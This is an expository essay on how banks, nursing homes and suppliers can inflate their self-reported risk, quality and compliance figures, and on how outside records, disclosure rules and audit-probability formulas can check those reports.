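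Plosser and Santos (2014), in *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, compared different banks' estimates of the chance that the same borrower would default, using 14,870 large loans that several banks had made jointly. One of the fifteen banks reported figures that were on average 25 percent below the median for the same loan, and another reported figures 69 percent above it. Banks with less capital, which had more to gain from a low figure, tended to report lower ones. When a bank's ratio of core capital to risk-weighted assets was one percentage point lower, its estimates averaged 0.07 percentage points lower, a tenth of the typical estimate of 0.7 percent. Across whole portfolios, the gap between low-capital and high-capital banks reached one percentage point, enough to change the risk-weighted size of a typical loan by 33 percent. The comparison shows which banks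 reported less risk than their peers, but not whose figures were right.

*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) compares banks' risk estimates with actual defaults in Germany, where 45 banks moved their loan portfolios one at a time to new rules that based capital requirements on the banks' own estimates. During the transition, a company could have one loan from a bank whose estimate determined the capital requirement and another from a bank whose estimate did not yet count. For the same company in the same year, estimates were 22 to 29 percent lower where they determined the capital requirement. If regulators had used actual default rates instead, the banks would have needed another €34.7 billion of capital for the loans under the new rules, an increase of 76 percent. The banks also charged higher interest on these loans than on those still under the old rules,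 which suggests that they knew about the risk they left out of their reports.

Banks also estimate the risk of their own trading. They report a daily loss that they expect to exceed on only one trading day in a hundred, or 0.63 days a quarter. Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, counted how often 16 large banks lost more than their reported figure. The average was 0.54 times a quarter, close to what honest estimates should produce. But after a bank's equity capital fell by one standard deviation, its losses exceeded the figure 1.17 more times in the following quarter. Honest errors should not be more common when a bank is short of capital, so the overall average hid the problem.

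Regulators place these banks in zones by the number of such days in the past year: green for up to four, yellow for five to nine, and red for ten or more. Banks in yellow face closer scrutiny and higher capital requirements. A bank near the edge of green therefore has a strong reason to report cautiously, but a bank that expects to be in yellow anyway has less to lose. Begley and colleagues grouped banks by the zone they seemed to be heading for, based on their previous three quarters. In the next quarter, banks heading for green exceeded their reported figure 0.28 times on average, compared with 2.38 times for those heading for yellow.

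A bank with many recent misses may have a bad model. Begley and colleagues reply that the quality of a bank's model is unlikely to change suddenly at the boundary, and they found a gap about as large when they compared only banks close to it. But they had only 24 quarterly observations in the yellow group, so the size of the effect is uncertain. If they are right, a cut-off can keep organisations careful until they cross it, then lose much of that effect.

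### How a score can rise without a lie

Few of these bankers need have knowingly written down a false number. Behn and colleagues stress that their findings are not about outright fraud, and one of their results supports this. When a bank moved an existing loan to the new rules, the bank's estimate for the borrower did not change significantly. But the shortfall was larger for loans that banks issued in the year after the reform than for loans from the year before, by about 0.8 percentage points in 2009 and 1 point in 2010. The bias seems to have entered when somebody had to make a new judgement.

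Room for judgement also made the bias worse. German banks that estimated several inputs to the capital formula had a wider gap between capital and losses than banks that estimated only the chance of default. Plosser and Santos found that the link between low capital and low estimates was stronger for private companies, which have less public information available about them. Mariathasan, Merrouche and Sizova found that the risk banks reported from their trading models depended on the simulation method and on how much past data they used. Banks with little equity tended to choose the less conservative methods.

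Compliance criteria leave similar room for interpretation. Suppose a criterion requires a firm to encrypt customers' files, and the firm does so on 18 of its 20 laptops. Someone who wants the points can mark the criterion as met by arguing that the policy covers every laptop and the last two are awaiting an update. A firm can also count plans as achievements. If it has signed a contract for security monitoring to start in March, it may count the monitoring in a January report because the rating will run for the rest of the year. The US defence scheme's rule against drafts and its 180-day grace period prevent some of this, because a supplier can report a minor gap honestly, along with its plan to fix it.

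The choice of what to assess can matter more than any single answer. A manufacturer might assess its new office network and leave out the old computers in the workshop, since customers' files are not supposed to be there. If the files stay in the office, the narrow scope is good security, because fewer machines need protection. But if engineers copy customers' drawings to the workshop every morning, an intruder could steal them from computers the assessment left out, without touching the office network.

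Small favourable readings add up. Imagine a valve maker assessed against the pump maker's 20 criteria, each worth five points. It clearly meets ten and clearly fails six, and competent assessors would split evenly on each of the other four. Their average score for the firm would be 60. The firm's manager, who needs 70, can get there by deciding all four in the firm's favour. If assessors judged each criterion independently, only one in 16 would decide all four that way. The manager could defend any one of these answers, so a customer would find grounds for suspicion only by looking at all four together.

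### What a different scale would change

If a single cut-off is the problem, an operator could add more tiers, or remove the tiers and reward every point. How well this works depends on whether larger lies are riskier than small ones. In this example, 50 firms have true scores of 45 to 94, one at each score, and care only about money. The full reward is $100,000 under every scheme. In the first case, each forged point has an expected cost of $10,000, as before. In the second, any overstatement carries a 10 percent chance of losing $500,000, so its expected cost is $50,000 whatever its size.

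| Reward | Each forged point costs $10,000 | Any overstatement costs $50,000 |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 at 70 | 9 firms overstate, by 45 points in total | 25 firms, 325 points |
| $20,000 at each of 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90 | 5 firms, 5 points | 25 firms, 825 points |
| $2,000 for each point from 45 to 95 | None | 25 firms, 950 points |

A finer scale almost removes the incentive to overstate if larger lies are riskier. But if forging one record is as risky as forging ten, the same 25 firms overstate under every scheme, and the finer scales give them a reason to overstate by more. The die-rolling experiments, in which many liars claimed less than the maximum, suggest that people are more reluctant to tell large lies. A scheme can strengthen this reluctance by making penalties grow with the size of the overstatement.

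The banks are a less encouraging precedent. Before Basel II, regulators sorted loans into a few broad groups, each with a fixed capital requirement. Banks responded by choosing the riskier loans within a group, which paid more interest and needed no more capital. Under Basel II's formula, the requirement rose smoothly with the estimated risk, and banks under-reported the risk. According to Behn and colleagues, they did so most for the safest companies, where the formula is steepest and a small reduction saves the most capital. Plosser and Santos found that low-capital banks under-reported risk more on risky loans, where a bank has to cut its estimate further for the same saving. The studies disagree about where the pressure to under-report is greatest, but both found under-reporting under a smooth formula.

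People may also add cut-offs to a continuous scale when they use it. The Regents exams were scored from 0 to 100, but diploma rules made 55 and 65 matter. Some public colleges and schools set their own requirements at 75 and 85, and there were small signs of manipulation at those scores too. The pump maker's customer has to decide whether to buy, so it will probably still pick a minimum if it is given a score out of 100, or ten tiers instead of two. Extra tiers also mean little if the difference between them is smaller than the ordinary disagreement between assessors.

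Operators can instead hide the required total from whoever judges the criteria. England's markers did not know the pass marks, and scores became distorted when they went back to papers that had just failed. A firm that grades itself knows the published cut-off, but it could record each answer before anyone adds up the points. This takes almost no effort, though a determined manager can ignore it.

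Replacing graded judgements with a yes-or-no test for each criterion leaves less room for generous readings. The Regents exams give some support for this. Manipulation was somewhat lower in maths and science, which relied more on multiple-choice questions, than in English and social studies. Scores on a June 2001 chemistry exam with only multiple-choice questions still jumped at the cut-offs, but much less than on similar exams. To raise a multiple-choice score, a teacher has to change a pupil's answer, which is harder to excuse than marking an essay generously.

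A yes-or-no test also creates a cut-off within each criterion. A firm that encrypts 19 of its 20 laptops gets the same zero as a firm that encrypts none, which gives it a strong reason to overlook the unencrypted one. Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2025), in *Model-Based Capital Regulation*, favour simple rules for banks, such as a minimum ratio of capital to total assets, which leaves no risk estimate to understate. But under that rule a bank must hold as much capital against a safe loan as against a risky one.

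Simple tests are also easier to pass with narrow effort, as the pump maker did by restoring one small folder. Changing the question each year would make that harder, but a fall in the average score could then mean either worse security or a harder question.

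## What an organisation's own records can prove

The customer wants evidence that the pump manufacturer can restore its data from backup. The manufacturer sends a log of a successful restore, dated last March and signed by a technician. If the log is genuine, it proves that one restore worked that day. The customer still doesn't know how many other attempts failed, or whether anyone has ever tried to restore the server that runs the workshop.

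A firm that keeps its own records can mislead a reader by forging a record, by omitting one or by never creating it.

| What the firm did | What the customer receives | What would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Forged a record | A log of a restore that never took place | The backup system's own history, or the technician |
| Omitted a record | The log of one success, without the logs of two failures | A complete list of attempts |
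| Never created a record | Nothing about the workshop server, which nobody tested | A list of servers and a rule that the firm must test each one |

Forgery is usually the riskiest option for the firm, because a false log can contradict other documents and is hard to pass off as an oversight. If the firm leaves out its failures instead, every page it sends is true, and an auditor could verify them all without finding a fault. Staff may also find it easier to leave out a page than to invent one. And if nobody ever tested the workshop server, the director can sincerely declare that the firm knows of no failed restores.

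### Why silence should look suspicious

In 1981 two economists argued that sellers should not be able to fool an intelligent buyer by leaving out bad news. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagined a seller of boxes of apples who may withhold information about the contents but may not lie. A box holds up to 100 apples, and buyers know that the seller has counted them. If the seller says that a box contains at least six, buyers conclude that it contains exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said so and charged more. If the seller says nothing, buyers assume that the box is empty, so the seller gains nothing by withholding the true number.

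Suppose five suppliers have true security scores of 40, 50, 60, 70 and 80, and each holds a genuine test report showing its score. If none of them publishes, a customer can only assume that each has the average score, 60. The suppliers on 70 and 80 therefore gain by publishing. The three still silent average 50, so the supplier on 60 publishes as well. The last two average 45, so the supplier on 50 publishes too. Only the supplier on 40 stays silent, so the customer can infer that its score is the lowest.

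Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved a general version for a salesman who can conceal any piece of data but cannot misreport it. Let v(x) be the quality that a buyer would expect after seeing all the salesman's data, x, and let m(x) be the quality that the buyer expects after hearing what the salesman chooses to report. The salesman can always show everything, so he will never settle for a report that makes the product look worse than the full data would. This means that

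m(x) ≥ v(x) for every x.

But a buyer who understands how the salesman chooses his reports will be right on average, so the average of m(x) must equal the average of v(x). If m(x) is also never below v(x), the two must be equal for every x. The salesman then gains nothing by concealing data, and the buyer learns everything that matters.

Grossman assumed that anyone could check the seller's statements after the sale at no cost, as a buyer can by counting apples. Sellers would then guarantee what they said, and buyers would ignore any statement without a guarantee. A forged restore log fails this condition unless the customer has some way to expose it. Milgrom acknowledged that his own model goes further and in effect assumes that the buyer can verify the statement "I have reported everything I know." Customers can rarely check that statement when a supplier grades itself.

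Milgrom also considered a buyer who has time for only a few pieces of data. In that case the salesman reports the most favourable ones, and a sceptical buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst of those. Suppose the pump maker runs a restore every month, and the customer asks for any three of the year's twelve logs. The firm sends the logs of its three fastest restores, which took two, three and four hours. The customer should conclude that each of the other nine restores took at least four hours or failed. The customer could learn more by choosing the three months itself.

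### When the reader does not know what exists

If some suppliers have no test report, a supplier's silence no longer proves a bad result. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, used this idea to explain why company managers withhold forecasts that would affect their share price. Investors cannot tell a manager who has bad news from one who has no news.

A larger version of the supplier example shows how much a bad supplier can gain by hiding its report. Suppose there are 100 suppliers, 20 at each of the scores 40, 50, 60, 70 and 80, and half of those at each score have no report. The 50 without reports have to stay silent, and their average score is 60. If the suppliers on 40 and 50 with reports hide them, the silent group grows to 70, with an average score of just under 56. No supplier wants to change its choice, because publishing a 50 would look worse than silence and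 publishing a 60 looks better. Even a customer who reasons perfectly will treat a silent supplier on 40 as if it had nearly 56. The suppliers with no report lose out, because customers also value them at nearly 56 when their true average is 60.

Customers think less of a silent supplier when fewer suppliers have an innocent reason for silence. If only ten of the 100 had no report, two at each score, customers would estimate a silent supplier's score at about 47, and only the suppliers on 40 would hide their results. A scheme can therefore make omission less attractive by requiring everyone to keep the same records, even before it checks any of them. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* has a similar example, in which a seller's test is sometimes inconclusive. A seller who learns that the product is poor keeps quiet, and buyers think the product is slightly better than it is.

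Readers may also not be suspicious enough. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) ran a laboratory game in which one player held private information and could reveal it to another or withhold it. The informed players disclosed good news and withheld bad news. Many of the other players were not sceptical enough about silence unless they received repeated feedback on their guesses, which a family choosing a nursing home once does not get. Informed players withheld more when they expected less suspicion, and on average they judged the other players correctly.

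A rule that forces firms to publish their test results can backfire if firms can choose not to test. Matthews and Postlewaite (1985), in *Quality Testing and Disclosure*, found that a seller will decline to test its product only if disclosure is mandatory. Without the rule, buyers take silence as a sign of a bad result, so a seller does better to test and publish. Under the rule, a seller with results would have to publish them, so buyers can believe a seller that says it has none. A scheme meant to establish whether the workshop server can be restored therefore has to require the test itself and count a missing test as a failure.

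### How nursing homes earned their stars

The American nursing home ratings combine an outside inspection with what the homes report about themselves. Han, Yaraghi and Gopal (2016) studied the ratings of 1,219 California homes from 2009 to 2013 in *Five-star ratings for sub-par service*. Each home's base rating of one to five stars came from an inspection about once a year. Homes reported their own data for two other domains, staffing and quality measures such as how many residents had serious falls. CMS, the federal agency that runs the ratings, added a star for each self-reported domain with five stars and took one away for each with one star, within the limits of the scale. A home with one star for its inspection could gain only one more, however good its self-reports.

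An average home with three stars for its inspection could therefore reach five by reporting five stars in both of the other domains. In the California data, 125 homes with three inspection stars gained two more in this way, while only four homes with five inspection stars lost two.

The rewards for a higher rating were substantial. Han and colleagues calculated the average profit per patient per day at each overall rating, and the most a home could add to that profit by raising its rating through self-reporting.

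| Stars | Average daily profit per patient | Highest overall rating after an inspection with this result | Possible gain in daily profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $8.52 | 2 | $0.72 |
| 2 | $9.23 | 4 | $4.01 |
| 3 | $10.44 | 5 | $6.44 |
| 4 | $13.25 | 5 | $3.63 |
| 5 | $16.88 | 5 | None |

For a home with 87 patients, about the average size in the data, $6.44 per patient per day comes to roughly $200,000 a year. Part of the difference may have other causes, since a well-run home could earn both more stars and more money.

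Over the five years, the share of homes with four or five stars overall rose from 35 to 55 percent. The share with four or five stars for quality measures rose from about 40 to 60 percent, and staffing ratings rose too. Inspection ratings did not change, but CMS awards inspection stars by ranking the homes within each state, so the distribution of stars would have stayed the same even if every home had improved. The unchanged inspection ratings therefore don't show that the improvement existed only in the homes' own reports.

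Han and colleagues therefore looked for other signs of inflation. They expected that, if the self-reports were accurate, homes reporting good staffing and quality would also do well in inspections. The correlation was only about 0.2, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. Between self-reports in one year and inspections in the next, it was slightly negative, at −0.094. This is weaker evidence of inflation than it looks, because the two self-reported domains also had a correlation of only about 0.2 with each other. The three domains may measure different things, since a home with plenty of nurses can still fail an inspection because of its kitchen.

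Among homes with five stars overall, those that inspectors had also given five averaged 2.4 patient complaints to the state, while those whose self-reports had raised them from three averaged 4.1. Homes with the same inspection result generally received similar numbers of complaints, whether or not their self-reports had raised their rating. Han and colleagues concluded that inspection results predicted quality but the stars gained through self-reporting did not.

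However, homes that climbed from four stars to five received fewer complaints than those that stayed at four, and the difference was significant in one of the two statistical tests. CMS had also already counted some of the complaints in its ratings, so the complaints data were not fully independent of the inspection results.

### How many homes were inflating

To estimate the number of inflators, Han and colleagues first picked out homes that they presumed honest. A home qualified in a given year if its self-reports had not raised its overall rating and it had received fewer complaints than the median for homes with similar self-reports. This gave 1,345 yearly records, which they used to build a model that predicts a home's rating from characteristics such as its size, ownership and financial incentive to gain stars. They then applied the model to the other 3,033 records and classed a home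 as a likely inflator if its actual rating was above the model's upper limit for that home.

With a 95 percent confidence interval, the model flagged 184 records, or about 6 percent of the suspect group and 4 percent of all records. The choice of interval is a statistical convention, and switching to 90 percent, which allows less room for error in the prediction, roughly doubled the estimate to 379 records, or 12.5 percent of the suspect group.

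Nobody checked the flagged homes' records, so the true figure could be lower or higher. The model was trained only on homes whose ratings had not risen, so it may have wrongly flagged a home that earned an extra star by hiring more nurses. On the other hand, a home with very few nurses could have exaggerated its staffing just enough to avoid losing a star. If it also had few complaints, it would have entered the honest group, because its overall rating had not risen.

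Han and colleagues found that larger homes were more likely to be inflators. But they counted complaints without weighing how serious each one was, and a home with 300 residents would normally receive more complaints than one with 30. The higher count alone would keep many large homes out of the honest group.

They also found that homes with more to gain were more likely to gain stars. This is partly arithmetic, because a home with five inspection stars has no possible gain in the table and cannot rise, while a home with three has the largest possible gain and can rise by two.

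### Falls that the hospital recorded

When a nursing home resident breaks a hip, a hospital usually treats the injury and bills Medicare, the federal health insurance programme that covers most older Americans. The government therefore receives a record of the injury that the nursing home did not write. HHS OIG's *Nursing Homes Failed To Report 43 Percent of Falls With Major Injury* (2025), by the inspector general of the US health department, compared these hospital records with the homes' own reports.

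Whenever a resident enters hospital, the nursing home must send CMS an assessment that gives the number of falls with major injury since the previous assessment. The investigators searched hospital records from July 2022 to June 2023 for patients with both a fall and a major injury, such as a fracture, a dislocated joint or a serious head injury. They matched these patients to nursing home assessments with a discharge date within a day of hospital admission. Of the 42,236 falls they identified this way, the homes had left 18,369 (43 percent) out of their assessments.

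CMS publishes each nursing home's rate of serious falls among long-stay residents and counts it towards the home's star rating. The national average was 3.4 percent. Homes with a published rate of 2 percent or less had failed to report almost two-thirds of the falls the investigators found, compared with about one-third for homes with a rate of 5 percent or more. One large home in New York had 13 of these falls but reported only three. It had a published rate of 1.3 percent and five stars.

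A home's published fall rate is its true rate multiplied by the share of falls it reports. A dangerous home that reports few of its falls can therefore rank ahead of a safe one, as in this invented example.

| Home | Serious falls per 100 residents | Share reported | Published rate | Published rank | True rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 100% | 4% | Worst | Best |
| B | 5 | 60% | 3% | Middle | Middle |
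| C | 8 | 25% | 2% | Best | Worst |

A family that chose the home with the lowest published fall rate would choose the one where residents fall most. Home A would look best if it reported fewer than half of its falls, so the ranking gives it a reason to under-report as the others do.

If a home publishes a fall rate of 2 percent but reports a third of its falls, its true rate is 6 percent. If another publishes 5 percent and reports two-thirds, its true rate is 7.5 percent. On these averages the first home is still safer, but the second's fall rate is only 1.25 times as high, instead of 2.5 times. The real figures therefore do not show that the whole national ranking is reversed, though individual homes vary much more than the averages, and some pairs will be ranked in the wrong order. Even this calculation is rough, because the published rates include falls that did not lead to a hospital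 stay paid for by Medicare. The inspector general said it could not work out the correct rates for this reason.

Small numbers make the ranking even less reliable. According to slides from LTCCC (2026), an advocacy group for nursing home residents, 69 percent of homes had three or fewer of these falls in the year. If a home had two and an employee forgot one, half of its falls would be missing.

### Concealment or neglect

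The inspector general did not investigate why homes left falls out, and the pattern fits more than one explanation. For-profit homes failed to report 45 percent of falls, non-profit homes 39 percent and government-owned homes 33 percent, as one would expect if money played a part. But homes failed to report only 27 percent of falls among long-stay residents, which count towards their stars, compared with 54 percent among short-stay residents, which do not. If homes had mainly been protecting their ratings, one would expect the long-stay figure to be higher. It may also be lower because staff keep better track of residents they have known for years.

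Differences between states also suggest that procedures matter. Homes failed to report 21 percent of falls in South Dakota and 64 percent in Washington, DC. The inspector general thought that some states might train or inspect their homes better than others. A home may also not know how badly a resident was hurt until the hospital takes an X-ray. CMS expects the home to correct the assessment when it finds out, but the assessment stays wrong if everyone forgets.

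An earlier comparison, HHS OIG's *Home Health Agencies Failed To Report Over Half of Falls* (2023), found that agencies that send nurses and carers to patients' homes had left 55 percent of 39,900 serious falls out of their patient assessments. In many other cases, the agency had submitted no assessment at all. The falls happened from July 2020 to June 2021, before CMS had published any agency's fall rate, and the rate affected neither the agencies' star ratings nor their payments. So reporting can be very poor even when a provider gains little from leaving events out.

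The effect on the published ranking was much the same. Agencies with low published fall rates had failed to report 78 percent of the falls, according to AAPC's trade press article *HHAs Called on the Carpet for Seriously Underreporting Falls*. Neglect can reverse a ranking as thoroughly as fraud can, because the most careless provider appears to have the fewest accidents.

CMS agreed with HHS OIG's two recommendations to make the nursing home data more accurate, and it is developing a measure that adds hospital records to the homes' own reports. It has also started auditing selected homes' medical records. Such an audit can find a fall that a nurse wrote in a resident's notes but left off the assessment, but only the hospital's record will reveal a fall that nobody at the home wrote down. HHS OIG still lists both recommendations as unimplemented and expects an update from CMS in January 2027.

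### Counting nurses from the payroll

CMS has already replaced one kind of self-report, nursing homes' staffing figures. In the period Han and colleagues studied, homes reported their staffing when inspectors came, so one report could stand for many months. Since 2017 they have had to submit each day's hours for every nurse and nursing assistant, taken from payroll records. CMS began publishing staffing figures based on these records in spring 2018.

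The daily data showed gaps that an annual average could not. *Payroll-Based Staffing Measures for Nursing Homes* (Williams, Zheng and White, 2019) covers about 15,650 homes in 2017 and 2018. Staffing was about 17 percent lower at weekends than on weekdays, and registered nurse staffing was 38 percent lower. About a fifth of homes had at least one weekend day in the quarter with no registered nurse. In 2022 CMS added weekend staffing to the ratings.

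A payroll is still one of the home's own records, but it is harder to falsify than a form because its main purpose is to pay people. A home that invents a nurse has to invent wages and tax payments too, and a real nurse whose hours are left out will soon complain. The home also has to account for every day, so it cannot report only its best week. It could still misdescribe what people did, for example by recording a manager's paperwork as nursing.

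Even accurate records do not guarantee a good measure. In 2022 CMS also began to rate homes on staff turnover, but it counted only employees who had worked at least 120 hours in their first 90 days, to exclude people who cover an occasional shift. Petterson, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible staffing churn in nursing homes*, used the same payroll data to recalculate turnover with everyone included. By 2022–2023, the official definition left out 45 percent of newly hired nursing staff. They included people who took a regular job and quit within days, the kind of turnover a family might most want to know about.

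When Petterson and colleagues counted everyone, annual turnover was about 19 percentage points higher. They sorted the homes into ten equal groups by turnover, and only 30 percent stayed in the same group under both definitions. A home could benefit from the narrower definition without falsifying anything. But the broader measure was no better at predicting the quality of care, so it is not clear that residents would have been better off if CMS had used it.

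### Records that somebody else holds

Tax authorities rely heavily on records from third parties. An employer reports an employee's wages and a bank reports interest, so a taxpayer who declares less contradicts a document the authority already has. No third party reports a plumber's cash jobs. Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011), in *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, measured the difference that third-party reporting makes in an experiment with more than 40,000 Danish taxpayers. The authorities thoroughly audited half of them, chosen at random, and did not audit the rest.

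An earlier version of the paper, *Unwilling or unable to cheat?*, put evasion at 0.3 percent for income that third parties reported and 37 percent for income that only the taxpayer reported. Third parties reported 95 percent of all income. On these figures, Danes failed to declare only about 2 percent of their income, but more than four-fifths of the undeclared income came from the 5 percent that nobody else reported. The gap between the two rates may be wider, because auditors can miss income that left no trace.

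In the die-rolling experiments, people lied surprisingly little about a roll that nobody else could see, but Danish taxpayers hid more than a third of the income that only they reported. NBER's summary of the research, *Evidence from a Tax Audit Experiment in Denmark*, attributes the low overall rate of evasion in advanced economies more to third-party reporting than to moral reluctance to cheat. But the researchers did not choose at random whose income third parties would report. Self-employed people have more income that nobody else reports, and they may differ from employees in other ways.

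The Danish figures suggest that an average level of honesty is not very informative for a rating scheme. If outside records confirm 19 of the pump maker's 20 criteria, the customer should concentrate on the twentieth. Some outside records would be easy to obtain. A company that stores the pump maker's backups knows when somebody last restored one, and a training company knows who attended its course. How the customer gets these records matters, because the pump maker could forward the training certificates of staff who attended and not mention the others. If the training company sends its full list, the customer can compare it with a staff list and see who is missing.

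Third-party records are not always independent or complete. An employer and a worker may both prefer wages in cash. Hospital records don't cover a resident who fell but stayed in the nursing home, and the inspector general warned that they may miss other falls because hospitals do not always fully record the cause of an injury. The problem is harder with AI developers, because they hold most of the test results on their own unreleased models and there may be no outside record to compare them with.

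An organisation's own records are sometimes enough to check its claims, if it created them for another purpose and cannot withdraw them. Columbia University had told U.S. News & World Report, which ranks American universities, that 82.5 percent of its undergraduate classes had fewer than 20 students. In 2022 Michael Thaddeus, a mathematics professor at Columbia, counted the classes in the university's public directory and put the share between 63 and 67 percent. Columbia later admitted that it had used outdated or incorrect methods for some of its figures, and published a new class-size figure of 57 percent. U.S. News moved it from second place to 18th. Thaddeus could check the figure because students need a public list of classes, whereas nobody outside a defence supplier needs a public list of its failed restores.

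## Checking a sample of reports

When no outside record exists, somebody has to visit the firm to check its report. Few scheme operators can afford to visit every firm, so they must choose which reports to check. Giving every report the same chance of an audit is the simplest plan, but it wastes money, because a firm that reports 20 out of 100 cannot have gained much by lying, while a firm that falsely reports 95 may have gained a great deal.

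### A floor and a rising chance of an audit

Meir, Wagner and Ben-Porat (2026), in *Truthful Reporting of Competence with Minimal Verification*, worked out how few audits an operator needs. They imagine a home exam in which students report their own scores and can cheat freely. The teacher can have some of them retake the exam under supervision, which reveals their true scores exactly. Scores run from 0 to 1, and every student wants the highest possible grade.

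The teacher first sets a floor, g. Anyone who reports g or less gets a grade of g and faces no audit. Anyone who reports a higher score, r, faces an audit with probability

(r − g) / (r + x),

where x is the heaviest penalty the teacher may impose. Students get the grade they reported if there is no audit or if the audit confirms it. If the audit shows that the report was false, the student gets −x. With g = 0.2 and x = 0.5, the teacher audits a report of 0.3 one time in eight and a report of 0.9 half the time.

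Lying never pays under this rule. A liar who reports r gets r without an audit and −x with one, so an audit costs the liar r + x. Multiplying that loss by the audit probability gives an expected cost of r − g. The liar's average grade is therefore

r − (r − g) = g,

however large the lie. Someone who falsely reports 0.9, for example, gets 0.9 half the time and −0.5 half the time, which averages 0.2. An honest student gets g or their true score, whichever is higher. Students who score above the floor therefore lose by lying, and those below it average g either way. The teacher can break that tie by auditing slightly more often than the formula requires.

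The earlier condition for the pump manufacturer, p × L ≥ G, is a special case. If the floor is zero and the only prize is a contract worth 1, the formula gives an audit probability of 1/(1 + x). A fine of $400,000 on a $100,000 contract makes x equal to 4, so the customer has to audit 20 percent of such claims, as before. A scheme with tiers must use the value of each tier in place of the score, because a firm that scores 69 but claims 70 gains a whole contract.

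### Why no other rule needs fewer audits

Meir and colleagues proved that no rule can do better than this one while meeting three conditions: honesty is a best choice whatever other people report, an honest person never gets less than their true score, and no grade falls below −x.

For any rule that meets these conditions, let m be the highest average grade that anyone can get by lying. Honest people must get at least m, or some of them would lie. Everyone with a true score below m therefore gets too high a grade, by at least as much as under a floor of m. An unaudited report of r earns at least r, so to stop liars from averaging more than m, the operator must audit that report with probability at least (r − m)/(r + x). A floor rule with g = m uses exactly that probability, so it never needs more audits than the other rule, and its errors are never larger.

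The operator still has to choose the floor. A higher floor means fewer audits but gives more people a grade they have not earned. The table shows the effect when true scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1.

| Floor | Share audited if a liar can only get zero (x = 0) | Share audited if x = 0.5 | Average error, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 45% | 0 |
| 0.2 | 48% | 27% | 2 |
| 0.4 | 23% | 14% | 8 |
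| 0.6 | 9% | 6% | 18 |

With a floor of 0.2, a fifth of the students get grades above their true scores. Their grades are 10 points too high on average, and a student with a true score of zero gains 20. Averaged over all students, the error is only 2 points.

The floor causes less error when few people have low scores. Using the distribution of American SAT scores, Meir and colleagues found that a teacher could audit 20 percent of students, with no penalty below zero, and keep the average error under 5 percent of the grade. In another example, the score is the share of income that a taxpayer may keep. The highest tax rate in their data was about 40 percent, so nobody's true score was below 0.6. A floor of 0.6 would therefore cause no errors, and the tax authority could keep everyone honest by auditing 30 percent of taxpayers and taking a cheat's whole income. A floor of 0.75, which caps the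 tax rate at 25 percent, would reduce the audits needed to 14.6 percent of taxpayers, with an average error of 0.003.

An operator can keep people honest without knowing the distribution of true scores, but it needs the distribution to predict the number of audits. If it doesn't know the distribution, it can set each firm's floor from the other firms' reports, so that no firm can influence its own floor. With n firms, the average error then exceeds the target by at most 1/n of the score range, or half a point out of 100 in a scheme with 200 firms.

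The rule is harshest in how it treats mistakes. An office manager who forgets the workshop and reports 0.70 instead of 0.65 gets −x, the same score a forger gets. The floor also gives a firm with a true score of 0.05 no reason to improve to 0.15, because it gets 0.2 either way.

The rule also depends on whether firms believe the announced audit probability. *Monitoring and enforcement of environmental regulations* (Telle, 2013) studies this using a small field experiment by Norway's environmental regulator. Announcing more frequent audits had no effect on firms' compliance, but firms complied substantially better after an actual audit. On-site audits also found more violations than firms' self-audits, which is evidence that firms under-reported them. The announcement could still have made firms' reports more accurate without improving compliance, as a greater chance of discovery can do in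 Harford's pollution model.

### Checking ten claims out of 110

An auditor who visits a firm may not have time to check everything it claimed. Suppose a defence supplier claims to meet all 110 security requirements, but 20 of the claims are false. The auditor picks ten at random and can always recognise a false one. The chance that the first claim is true is 90/110. If it is, the chance that the second is also true is 89/109, and so on down to 81/101 for the tenth. Multiplying these fractions gives a 12 percent chance that all ten are true, so the auditor has an 88 percent chance of finding at least one false claim.

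| False claims among the 110 | Chance of finding at least one by checking 10 | By checking 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 18% |
| 5 | 38% | 64% |
| 10 | 63% | 88% |
| 20 | 88% | 99% |

An auditor who checks a small sample of claims is likely to catch a firm that lied about everything but likely to miss a single lie. This is a problem for a scheme with a cut-off score, where one lie can lift a firm over the cut-off and win it a contract. If a defence supplier falsely claims to meet a single five-point requirement, an auditor who checks ten of its 110 claims at random will miss the lie ten times out of eleven. A customer that audited every supplier this way would have to threaten each with a loss of $1.1 million to deter such a lie for a $100,000 contract.

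Partial checks work much better when the reward rises point by point. Under the floor rule with g = 0.2 and x = 0.5, a supplier that meets 98 of the 110 requirements and claims 99 raises its score by only 0.009. The operator audits half of such reports, and an auditor who checks ten of the 99 claims has a 10 percent chance of finding the false one. The supplier therefore has a 5 percent chance of losing 1.4, an expected loss of 0.07, which is nearly eight times the gain.

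Auditors can also improve their chances of finding a false claim by choosing which requirements to check. Past audits might suggest that a supplier's false claim is most likely to be about one of 30 difficult requirements. If it is, checking ten of those will find it a third of the time. An auditor who finds a false claim in a sample of ten cannot tell whether the report contains five or 30, so the sensible next step is to check the rest.

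### Checks that can be wrong in either direction

An auditor who spot-checks an honest firm's claims will find them all true, but the results of other checks depend on chance. Suppose the pump maker correctly reports that 60 percent of its staff can recognise a fraudulent email. The customer tests 20 employees, and between 50 and 70 percent of them pass, depending on who is at work that day. If the customer imposed a fixed penalty whenever the result differed from the report, it would often punish an honest firm.

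A proper scoring rule avoids this. It is a payment formula under which people do best, on average, by reporting the true value, even if each individual check is inexact. In the example that Meir and colleagues use, a firm that reports r and gets a test result of s receives

2rs − r².

If the mean of s is the true value t, the firm receives 2rt − r² on average. This equals t² − (r − t)², which is highest when r = t. Suppose the pump maker's test gives 0.5 or 0.7 with equal probability. If the pump maker truthfully reports 0.6, it receives 0.24 or 0.48, an average of 0.36. If it reports 0.9, it receives 0.09 or 0.45, an average of 0.27.

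The operator cannot apply this formula only to the reports it audits and accept the rest as submitted. Suppose it audits half of all reports and grades the others at their reported score, r. The pump maker, whose true score is 0.6, then gets an average grade of 0.48 if it reports truthfully and 0.6 if it reports a perfect 1. Meir and colleagues proved that this approach keeps people honest only if the operator audits everyone, and that adding a constant to the unaudited grades does not change this.

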